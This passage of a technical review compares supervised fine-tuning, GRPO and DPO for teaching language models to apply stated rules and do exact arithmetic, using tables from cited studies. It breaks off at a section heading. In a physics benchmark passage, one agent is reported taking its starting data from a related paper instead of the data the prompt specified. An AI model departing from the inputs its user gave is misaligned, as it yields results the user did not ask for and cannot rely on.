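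Lin and colleagues call this the frozen-prompt hypothesis, and they tested it by varying the rule in training while keeping the loss function the same. For Sokoban, they picked four random words for each training example and stated in the prompt which word meant which direction. For the card game, they used several sets of values, such as 8 for all three face cards, or 7 for a jack, 8 for a queen and 9 for a king.

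In Sokoban, the two models' success rates with renamed commands rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and their scores in the fake environment fell to zero. With the original commands, their success rates fell slightly, from 98% to 91% for Qwen and from 92% to 91% for Llama.

The card results show which failures varied prompts can and can't fix. Each cell gives the percentage of hands Qwen solved, followed by the percentage Llama solved.

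| Training | Face cards worth 10, as in training | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, one rule | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT on reasoning, one rule | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 |
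| GRPO after brief SFT | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 |

Training on varied rules helped a lot when the face cards were worth 5, a number the models had often seen in training. It barely helped when the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, which is the test that Chu and colleagues used. Even models trained to read the rule scored 6% or 7% on that test, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a model ignored the rule.

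### What written reasoning adds

When the training examples included a chain of thought, both models solved most hands with the larger numbers. They solved 86% of hands with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, even though the rule never varied in training. They also solved 80% of hands that contained a number from 14 to 19.

A plausible reason is that the card game requires a search. A model trained only on answers has to write the formula without trying any combinations first. A model trained on reasoning can try one, see that it gives 33, and try another. (Learning arithmetic from examples has difficulties of its own, which affect both models.)

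In Sokoban, training on reasoning wasn't enough to make the models apply the rule. When the test replaced the commands with arbitrary symbols, models trained on reasoning with one set of commands solved only 22% (Qwen) and 21% (Llama) of puzzles. Models trained on reasoning with varied commands solved 100% and 99%.

Results were weakest on five-card hands, which never appeared in training, and the best SFT model solved 29% of them. Four different numbers can form 7,680 expressions using the four basic operations, counting equivalent ones separately, while five can form 430,080. A search procedure that works for four cards may therefore be far too slow for five. Models trained with reinforcement learning also struggled, but one of them, Llama, had the highest score at 37%.

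Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT can match reinforcement learning when it has the right data. To get their reasoning examples, however, they first trained Qwen3-8B on each task with reinforcement learning, then sampled 16 answers to every question and kept the correct ones. The experiment shows that SFT can pass a working procedure from one model to another, but not that developers could have obtained the procedure without reinforcement learning.

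Other choices also favour their conclusion. They saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best average across the test conditions, which probably inflates the scores. Their reinforcement learning run on Sokoban with Llama reached only 43% even with the original commands, so it is a weak baseline.

### Training for longer, on better examples

The usefulness of reasoning examples also depends on their quality and on how long the model trains on them. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 20,480 mathematics problems and long solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. They trained several base models on these examples and tested them on other subjects. None of the tests changes a rule between training and testing, so the results are evidence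 about whether SFT transfers to new kinds of problem, but only indirect evidence about whether it teaches a model to read the prompt.

Performance often fell before it rose. Qwen3-14B-Base's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 37.5% to 15.5% after 20 updates, then rose to 42.0% after one pass through the data and 54.5% after eight. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of an answer, its score at the same points went from 64.2% to 35.6%, then 58.2%, then 68.4%. These are averages over three training runs. The IFEval score was still below its starting value after one pass, so stopping there would have suggested that SFT damages instruction-following.

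Too little training probably doesn't explain the collapse in the card game and Sokoban, though. Lin and colleagues trained on answers alone for up to 15 passes, and success under changed instructions typically rose briefly before falling to near zero. When a model can fit the examples without using the rule, extra passes are more likely to strengthen its tendency to answer without the rule.

The quality of the training solutions made a large difference. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on human-written solutions to the same problems, its programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Many of these solutions were short, and some had missing steps. Training on short but clean solutions, made by removing the exploratory reasoning from Qwen3-32B's answers, raised the score slightly, from 37.5% to 40.3%.

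They also trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic game very similar to GeneralPoints, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The examples showed long attempts at a solution, including dead ends and checks. After training on this game alone, Qwen3-14B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition problems rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Chu and colleagues had trained on GeneralPoints with only the finished formula in each example, and their model did worse when the card values changed. The two experiments used different models and tests, but they suggest that SFT can teach a general way of searching if the examples show the search.

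A small model may copy only the appearance of reasoning. Training on the same mathematics examples raised Qwen3-14B's score on the MATH500 problem set from 77.8% to 95.1%, but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 58.9% to 56.2%. In one answer, the smaller model wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers, until it reached its length limit.

Ren and colleagues then compared SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, questions, batch size, maximum answer length and number of updates. They tried two versions of GRPO, one that gave a bonus for correct formatting only when the answer was right and one that gave it even when the answer was wrong.

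| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| GRPO, bonus only if correct | 86.6% | 19.7% | 44.0% | 51.2% | 65.9% |
| GRPO, bonus regardless | 86.0% | 17.0% | 43.1% | 49.3% | 69.7% |

They warn against treating this as a general ranking of the methods, because the comparison didn't match total computation or the amount of generated text, and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward and other settings. SFT also had the advantage of examples from a model with more than twice as many parameters, while GRPO learned only from the smaller model's own attempts.

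### How many solutions the model sees

Other comparisons have favoured reinforcement learning by giving it more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that researchers often give both methods the same number of questions. With GRPO, the model may write eight rollouts for each question, while SFT uses a single correct solution.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on twelve sets of tasks outside mathematics. The untrained model averaged 33.8 points and the GRPO model 43.8. They then varied the SFT data, taking solutions from the GRPO model:

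- With one correct solution for each question it could solve, SFT reached 38.7.
- They next matched the number of correct rollouts that had occurred during GRPO, which gave about 39,600 examples. This brought SFT to just below the GRPO model.
- Matching all the rollouts meant adding about 98,600 wrong ones. SFT then reached 43.7, practically the same as GRPO.

Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions helped because many of them contain correct intermediate steps. That may hold for general reasoning, but training on wrong solutions is a doubtful way to teach a model to apply rules exactly. A tax solution that ends in $11,662.50 because it misreads "or part thereof" is also mostly correct, and a model trained on it would learn the misreading along with the correct steps.

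The best SFT result, 44.4, came from replacing a tenth of the data with solutions by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. Hou and colleagues describe this as better than reinforcement learning, but the lead is 0.6 points and each score has a standard error of about 0.4. Repeating the training could also change the scores, so it is safer to say that SFT matched GRPO.

It did so only with the help of GRPO's own output. When all the solutions came from Qwen3-14B, SFT averaged 36.7 even with the full number of rollouts. The gap was smaller for a second base model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 39.7 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions and 42.5 after GRPO.

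Training on many different solutions seems to matter more than using more computation. When Hou and colleagues kept the amount of training roughly constant but repeated a smaller set of rollouts, performance outside mathematics fell. Ren and colleagues found that eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Hou's result, because they reduced the number of questions rather than the number of solutions to each question. Their best results came from eight passes through all 20,000.

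To explain why variety helps, Hou and colleagues analyse a very simple model with one attention layer, the component that determines which parts of the prompt affect the answer. Each question has *K* possible clues, each pointing to its own correct answer, and most training examples use the same clue. They prove that, for large *K*, a model trained with SFT answers new prompts containing only one clue almost perfectly if that clue's answer made up at least 1/log *K* of the training answers. If the share was 1/*K* or less, the model is right at most half the time. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally, so the model learns all the clues.

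The frozen prompt loosely resembles an extreme case of this result, because no training example uses any other rule. But the proof assumes that the clues for every correct answer can appear in the training prompts, and a rule that never appears in training gives reinforcement learning no reward to learn from either.

Some of the improvement outside mathematics may have nothing to do with reasoning. In the experiment with one solution per question, two versions of the MMLU-Pro test account for about three-quarters of the gap between GRPO and SFT on the GRPO model's solutions. The test offers ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, yet the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. Most likely, it often failed to give its answer in the format the scoring program required.

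Training hardly changed scores on GroundCocoa, a flight-booking test that was the closest of the tests to applying a written policy. The untrained model scored 34.7, the GRPO model 34.8, and the SFT models in the same experiment between 33.2 and 37.0.

### Which failures come from SFT itself

Models ignore a stated rule mostly because of their training data, since varying the rule in the training prompts largely fixed the problem without changing the training method. But SFT may make the problem worse. In Sokoban with arbitrary symbols, Qwen solved 55% of puzzles after GRPO and 22% after SFT on reasoning, although both training runs apparently used only the original commands.

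One possible reason is that SFT moves a model further from its starting point. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the loss for changing the parameters:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{start}} \rVert^2$$

A larger *α* keeps the parameters *θ* closer to their original values. With *α* at 0.5, Llama's success in Sokoban with numbered commands rose from zero to 62%, but its success with the original commands fell from 92% to 77%. In the card game, the same penalty cut its success under the training rule from 71% to 15%. The penalty preserved some of the model's ability to follow instructions, but it also made the model learn the task less well. Varied prompts worked better both for preserving that ability and for learning the task.

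The difficulty with unfamiliar numbers also came largely from the data, because training on examples with reasoning mostly fixed it. However, SFT depends on reasoning supplied from outside, and better data can't remove that limitation. In all three later studies, the successful examples came from a model that was larger or had already been through reinforcement learning. SFT raises the probability of the solutions in its training data, but it doesn't include a search for new ones.

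The cause of the errors on five-card hands is less clear. SFT scored 29% or below even with reasoning and varied rules, and reinforcement learning did only somewhat better. A tax bill that depends on more interacting rules than any training example may pose a similar problem, and changing the training method might not solve it.

The SFT examples in *DeonticBench* had no written reasoning and used a single policy for all the baggage cases, which are the two weaknesses that Lin and colleagues fixed. The weak tax results are therefore poor evidence of what SFT could do with better examples. The strong baggage result is equally poor evidence that the model read the policy, because a model that had memorised the fees could also have produced it.

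The rule changes in the card game and Sokoban fit into a line or two of the prompt. One altered clause in a long statute may be much harder for a model to detect. The baggage problems would make a good test because scripts calculate the correct totals. Researchers could change the fees and allowances, recalculate the answers, train a model on many versions of the policy, and test it on a version left out of training.

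## Why is exact arithmetic hard to learn from examples?

A model can read a rule correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong, as the card game with unfamiliar card values suggested. Researchers usually use multiplication to study this difficulty because they can generate as many problems as they need, check answers automatically and make the problems harder by adding digits.

### What each digit depends on

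To work out 37 × 48 on paper, a person multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, adds the products that belong in the same column and carries the excess to the left.

| Column | Products of digits | Carried in | Running sum | Digit written | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 7 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 52 | 5 | 57 | 7 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 4 = 12 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
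| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 1,776. In general, let *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units, which have index 0. The running sum in column *k* and the digit written there are

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10$$

where the second term of the sum is the carry. Each digit therefore depends on the products in its own column and, through the carry, on those in every column to its right.

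A model that writes the answer to a multiplication problem from left to right, without intermediate steps, has to start with the leading digit, which long multiplication produces last. That digit can depend on every digit in the problem. For example, 37 × 54 is 1,998 and 37 × 55 is 2,035, so raising one digit by 1 changes all four digits of the answer.

Many experiments make the task easier by having the model write the units digit first. The model still has to track carries. If the running sum in the tens column is 57, for example, only the 7 appears in the answer, and the model has to keep the carried 5 in its internal state or work it out again to get the next digit right.

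### Training on answers alone

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. This was the smallest case they could find in which ordinary training fails and a different kind of training works. Their main model had only two layers and learned from scratch on 80,800 problems, with every number written units digit first.

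| Training | Layers | Products fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and answers | 2 | About 1% |
| Problems and answers | 12 | About 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Problems and answers, with an extra loss for the running sums | 2 | 99% |

The two-layer model trained on problems and answers got about 81% of the individual digits right, and extending training from 13 passes through the data to 60 didn't improve its accuracy.

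In the version with written steps, the examples at first showed the whole calculation. For 12 × 34, this would be 48 + 360, a running total of 408, and then the answer. After each pass, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer were left. The model eventually gave perfect answers with no written steps, so two layers were enough to do the calculation, and the difficulty was in learning it.

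The extra loss gave the model similar help without any written steps. As the model wrote each of the eight digits, a simple linear formula tried to read the running sum from its internal state, and training penalised the error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} (z_k - \hat{c}_k)^2$$

Here *z*ₖ is the formula's estimate of the running sum and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. (The researchers averaged this penalty over two parts of the model.)

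With ordinary training, the model learned the units, the tens and the leading digit first, then the hundreds. It never learned the four digits in between. The thousands digit depends on ten products of digits, whereas the leading digit can often be guessed from the rough size of the answer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports the same weakness in middle digits and notes that models sometimes get the first digit of a product right and the last one wrong, although the last digit needs only one multiplication.

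A likely reason training gets stuck is that partial progress on a middle digit barely reduces the loss. If a model includes only nine of the ten products that go into the digit, the digit it writes will usually still be wrong, and the loss on it doesn't show which product is missing. A loss on the running sum, by contrast, falls as the estimate gets closer.

Bai and colleagues then compared the models' internal workings. They changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured the effect on the model's scores for each digit of the answer. In the model trained only on answers, the scores for the middle digits of the answer didn't respond properly to some of the problem digits that determine them. The model trained on disappearing steps had learned a systematic method in which its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second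 layer retrieved the results needed for the current digit.

Bai's experiment suggests that how transformers solve multi-step problems depends on their training, since the same small network learned a procedure once it received help with the intermediate results. This qualifies the argument in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) that transformers solve such problems by matching fragments of calculations they saw in training, without necessarily learning a general procedure. Bai and colleagues also cite an earlier two-billion-parameter model that reached 95%, so 1% is not a general limit for ordinary fine-tuning.

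*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication to how the digits are laid out. On a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can learn to multiply. This is good evidence that multiplication is a simple task in itself. But language models receive their prompts as a line of text, so the finding doesn't remove the difficulty for them.

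### How language models add

Researchers looking inside large language models have found them doing arithmetic by using several partial methods at once, rather than the column-by-column method taught in school.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) finds that GPT-J, an older open model, represents numbers as points on a helix. The model adds two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the sum, much like turning the hand of a clock.

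Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that adds numbers using several circles in parallel. On a circle with a period of 5, numbers with the same remainder after division by 5 share a position. To add 6 and 8, the model computes that the sum is even and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by either 5 or 10. These remainders fit 4, 14 and 24 equally well, so the model also needs some information about the size of the sum.

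*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes an earlier finding by Lindsey and colleagues that one pathway in a model estimates the rough size of a result while another produces its exact last digit. The paper's own experiments found separate circuits (small groups of connected components) for different digit positions.

Carries are a weak point of this arrangement. According to *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a model estimates the carry into a column as a continuous quantity, with some noise, and then rounds it down to a whole number. Take the thousands column of 2,748 + 1,251. The three columns to its right each add up to 9, so the quantity is

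$$\Phi = 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999$$

and the correct carry is 0. If noise pushes the estimate up by just 0.001, the carry becomes 1 and the model writes 4,999 instead of 3,999.

If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and *δ* is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is approximately

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

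where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. With *σ* at 0.1, for instance, a model would get the carry wrong almost half the time when Φ is 0.999, but less than once in a million times when Φ is 0.5. Two sums with the same number of digits can therefore differ enormously in difficulty. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that, in some models, errors on these close carries occur independently of one another, like repeated flips of a biased coin.

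Multiplication doesn't follow the same pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems and had them answer immediately. For one model, Qwen3.5-2B, they tested whether the theory of noisy carries could predict its errors on two-digit problems. The theory predicted them less well than assuming the same error rate everywhere, although problems without carries were still easier than problems with many.

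Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. For 37 × 48 = 1,776, a typical error of this kind would be 1,756 or 1,796. Bolton and colleagues infer that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it isn't a general feature of language models.

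An error of 1.1% in the $9,675 of tax from the worked example would come to about $106.

### Why written steps help

Written steps split a large calculation into smaller ones whose results the model can reuse. In supervised fine-tuning, they also give the model a target for each intermediate result, which the final answer alone doesn't provide.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, tested what share of training examples need to include the steps for a model to learn multiplication. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 808,000 problems, with numbers of four, five or seven digits. Some examples showed the full school method and the rest only the answer. The models learned quickly when every example included the steps. When only 10% or 25% did, accuracy stayed near zero if the model always chose its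 most probable next token.

Some of these models had nevertheless learned the method. When the researchers sampled answers at random, the models wrote out the steps about as often as the training examples did. Answers with written steps were usually right, and the rest were guesses. Always choosing the most probable token hid this ability, because starting with an immediate answer was more common.

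GRPO then raised accuracy from almost zero to about 100% in some of these cases. Rollouts with written steps were right far more often than guesses, so the reward made the model write steps more often. This worked only if the earlier training had taught the model something about the method. With seven-digit numbers and steps in 10% of the examples, the model never learned from the steps, and GRPO failed too.

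The steps also have to be small enough for the model to learn. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with about 10.6 million parameters that learned to split 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3). It multiplied the parts correctly, including the zeros, but its accuracy on multi-digit multiplication was 0%. It could add two numbers almost perfectly, but the required format made it add all the resulting terms, up to nine, in a single step. Bai and colleagues' examples avoid this by writing a running total after each addition.

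The paper concludes that a six-layer transformer cannot add nine terms at once. That is doubtful, since Bai's two-layer model learned to do a comparable calculation internally. Bai's model had the advantage of writing the units first, but its success suggests that the six-layer model failed at least partly because of its training.

Fine-tuning on one written method can lower the accuracy of a model that can already multiply. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, on sets of solutions that each used one method, either column multiplication, splitting a number into parts, or rounding and then correcting the result. They attribute the resulting drop in accuracy to the original models already using methods suited to the numbers. Rounding works well for 49 × 51, which is 50² − 1, but helps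 little with 87 × 96.

### Longer numbers

A model that has learned to multiply four-digit numbers from written steps often fails when the numbers get longer. At each step, the model has to find the right digits and do a small calculation with them. Training on four-digit numbers gives it plenty of practice with the calculation, but none in finding a fifth digit or keeping track of a longer list of partial results. It can therefore multiply each pair of digits correctly and still add the wrong products together.

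In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to multiply numbers of a single length, rewarding only exactly correct products, and then tested them on other lengths. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on three- or four-digit numbers, and also improved on neighbouring lengths. When trained only on five-digit numbers, it still had zero accuracy after 1,000 updates. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned from four-, five- and six-digit numbers, and also improved on numbers of up to nine digits. Both models did much worse on numbers far longer than those in training.

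Mixing number lengths helped when the gaps between them were small. The models then learned the shortest numbers first and the longer ones soon after. With large gaps, such as three, six and nine digits for the smaller model, progress stalled for long periods, and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero.

In a master's thesis, *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, Tattersall (2026) found something similar with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Tattersall trained it on every combination of two-digit to five-digit numbers and asked it to write out its reasoning.

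| Digits in the two numbers | Before training | Standard GRPO | Best variant of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 30% | 91% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 0% | 72% | 92% |
| 5 × 5 | 0% | 24% | 69% |
| 6 × 3 (not in training) | 1% | 64% | 80% |

The best variant selected more problems of suitable difficulty and changed how training handled problems on which every rollout got the same reward. Each variant was trained only once, for 24 hours, and tested on 100 problems of each kind, so small differences mean little. The thesis still supports Huang's finding that easier problems can help a model learn harder ones, since the same model learned nothing from five-digit numbers alone.

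The 6 × 3 problems are only a mild test of longer inputs. Each includes a number longer than any in training, but requires 18 products of digits, fewer than the 25 needed for the 5 × 5 problems the model trained on.

### What larger models can do

Larger models can multiply longer numbers, but their accuracy still falls as the numbers grow. Balter and colleagues tested models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Qwen family. They measured a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits. By this measure, 37 × 48 scores 16, and 38,700 × 25, the multiplication needed to find 25% of $38,700, scores 35. Accuracy was often close to zero on problems that scored above 100, the score for two five-digit numbers with no zeros.

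When the same problems were presented as text, images or speech, the models could report the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even where they often multiplied them wrongly, so misreading the numbers wasn't the main cause of the errors.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that the leading models it tested scored above 50% when multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, while smaller models' scores collapsed at four digits. All of them failed at 15 digits, although they could still add large numbers.

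These results don't set a general limit on the calculations AI systems can carry out. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found the errors were in the human experts' solutions.

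The agents could write and run programs in both versions of the test, so the scores don't measure how well a model calculates unaided. Each agent attempted each version only once, so the difference between 49 and 46 could be chance.

When the agents could use computers for the arithmetic, several of the remaining errors came from setting up the calculation incorrectly. One problem required the agents to adapt published equations from five dimensions to four, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional equations unchanged when they had web access. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper instead of using the data specified in the prompt, but only when it could search the web.

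## What can preference optimisation add when right and wrong answers look alike?

A right and a wrong solution to a rule-based problem can differ by one misread phrase. In the running tax example, one solution counts four reductions of the deduction and gives $11,675, while the other counts three and gives $11,662.50. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the contrast between two answers, so it seems suited to such cases. But its loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so the loss can improve while the right answer becomes less likely.

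### What the loss measures

For a prompt *x*, a better answer *y*₊ and a worse answer *y*₋, the loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *p*_θ is the probability under the model in training, and *p*_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began, so the difference in the square brackets measures how much the gap between the two answers has widened. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns this into a number between 0 and 1, used as the model's estimated probability that *y*₊ is the better answer. The setting *β* controls how close the model stays to its starting point. With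 a small *β*, the gap has to widen a lot before the loss levels off.

The table shows two ways of widening the gap when *β* is 0.1.

| | Log-probability of right answer | Log-probability of wrong answer | Widening of the gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −11 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both answers become less likely | −12 | −18 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Only the wrong answer becomes less likely | −10 | −16 | 5 | 0.474 |

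In the middle row, the right answer's log-probability has dropped by 2, so the answer is about one seventh (*e*⁻²) as likely as before. The loss is the same as in the bottom row, where the right answer's probability has not fallen.

The loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, long after the model ranks the answers correctly. For the loss to reach 0.1 in this example, the gap would have to widen by about 22.5, so the ratio of the two probabilities would have to grow about six-billion-fold.

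In the tax example, this growth has to come from a small part of the text. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The two solutions are identical until one has "four" and the other "three", so the terms for everything before that word cancel. The loss therefore does not directly encourage keeping the shared steps likely, such as working out that the income is $3,500 over the threshold.

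After that word, most of the wrong solution is correct arithmetic based on a wrong count. DPO makes these steps less likely too, because the pair doesn't mark where the error is.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the better answers falls while the loss improves. Several groups had already noticed this and attributed it to causes such as limited model capacity or long answers. Razin and colleagues found it even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers.

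Researchers asked models whether they agreed with a statement and trained them to prefer one reply over another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this did little harm because the probability went to variants such as "yes".

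Their explanation starts from how a model scores each possible next token, by comparing the token's vector with a vector representing the text so far. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves the text's vector in the direction of the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If the two tokens are similar, that direction may align more closely with a third token's vector than with the preferred token's.

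A simplified version of the tax example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the vectors for "three", "four" and "five" are the numbers 3, 4 and 5, and stay fixed during training. The difference between "four" and "three" is +1, so training the model to prefer "four" to "three" shifts the scores towards higher numbers, and "five" gains most.

| Next word | Probability before | Probability after |
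|---|---|---|
| three | 30% | 2% |
| four | 60% | 37% |
| five | 10% | 61% |

"Four" was twice as likely as "three" and is now twenty times as likely, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.585. But the most likely word is now one that appears in neither solution. Real token vectors have many dimensions and models represent numbers in more complicated ways, so this example illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to predict what a particular model would do.

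For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. If *H*₊ and *H*₋ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the better and worse answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_+, H_- \rangle - \lVert H_+ \rVert^2$$

where a higher value means that the answers are more alike to the model. When the two sums have the same magnitude, the score can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only if they are identical.

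To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The better answers lost the most probability in the sets with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, didn't predict displacement. So shared wording alone doesn't show that the two tax solutions are a risky pair, but they are probably also similar by the internal measure, because the model's vectors are identical up to the first word that differs.

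Displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both the better and the worse answers became much less likely on test data too.

### Keeping the right answer likely

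The simplest repair is to add a term that rewards the model for keeping the right answer likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log p_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{|y_+|}$$

where |*y*₊| is the number of tokens in the right answer and *α* sets the weight of the new term. If the right answer in the first table has 50 tokens and *α* is 1, the term adds 0.24 in the row where both answers become less likely and 0.20 in the row where only the wrong one does. The total is then 0.714 in one case and 0.674 in the other, so the loss no longer treats them as equal. Both are still better than the starting value of 0.893, so the term discourages displacement without ruling it out.

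They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and an automatic check of the final answers sorted the solutions into right and wrong.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions | 61.8% |
| SFT on the right solutions alone | 65.2% |
| DPO with the added term, same pairs | 73.1% |
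| The same, with twice as many pairs | 74.8% |
| Two rounds, with new pairs for the second | 78.0% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% |

Without the added term, DPO did worse than SFT on the right solutions alone, and the right solutions became less likely during training. SFT made the right solutions more likely, but it also made the wrong ones nearly as likely, presumably because the two had so much in common. The combined loss made the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This is good evidence that a wrong answer can add something that a right answer alone doesn't provide.

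The lower rows of the table show results for replacing the pairs as the model changes, since a fixed set may contain mistakes that the model no longer makes. Pang and colleagues had the updated model write new solutions after each round, which helped more than doubling the number of pairs in a single round did. All the rounds used the same problems, and the gains shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth.

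*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) tested how accuracy changes with the number of attempts sampled per problem to form preference pairs. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 49.2% on the MATH benchmark with six attempts and 51.2% with either twelve or thirty. Drawing every attempt from the current model gave 49.5%, slightly less than the usual mixture of attempts from current and earlier models, so pairs from the newest model alone aren't always better.

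Another repair is to compare single steps instead of whole solutions. In *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024), the two options are alternative next steps after the same reasoning, and the DPO loss applies only to them. In the tax example, both steps would follow the statement that the excess is $3,500, but one would count four reductions and the other three. This avoids penalising the correct arithmetic after the miscount. However, the wrong step still has to be identified, which can't be done by checking only the final figure. Shorter comparisons also don't prevent displacement by themselves, since Razin and colleagues found it with single-token answers.

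Their preferred remedy was to discard pairs whose answers are too similar. In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate further. For exact rules, however, this remedy may discard the near misses, such as an answer with four reductions paired with one with three, that show most precisely which phrase the model misread.

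### A misleading negative result

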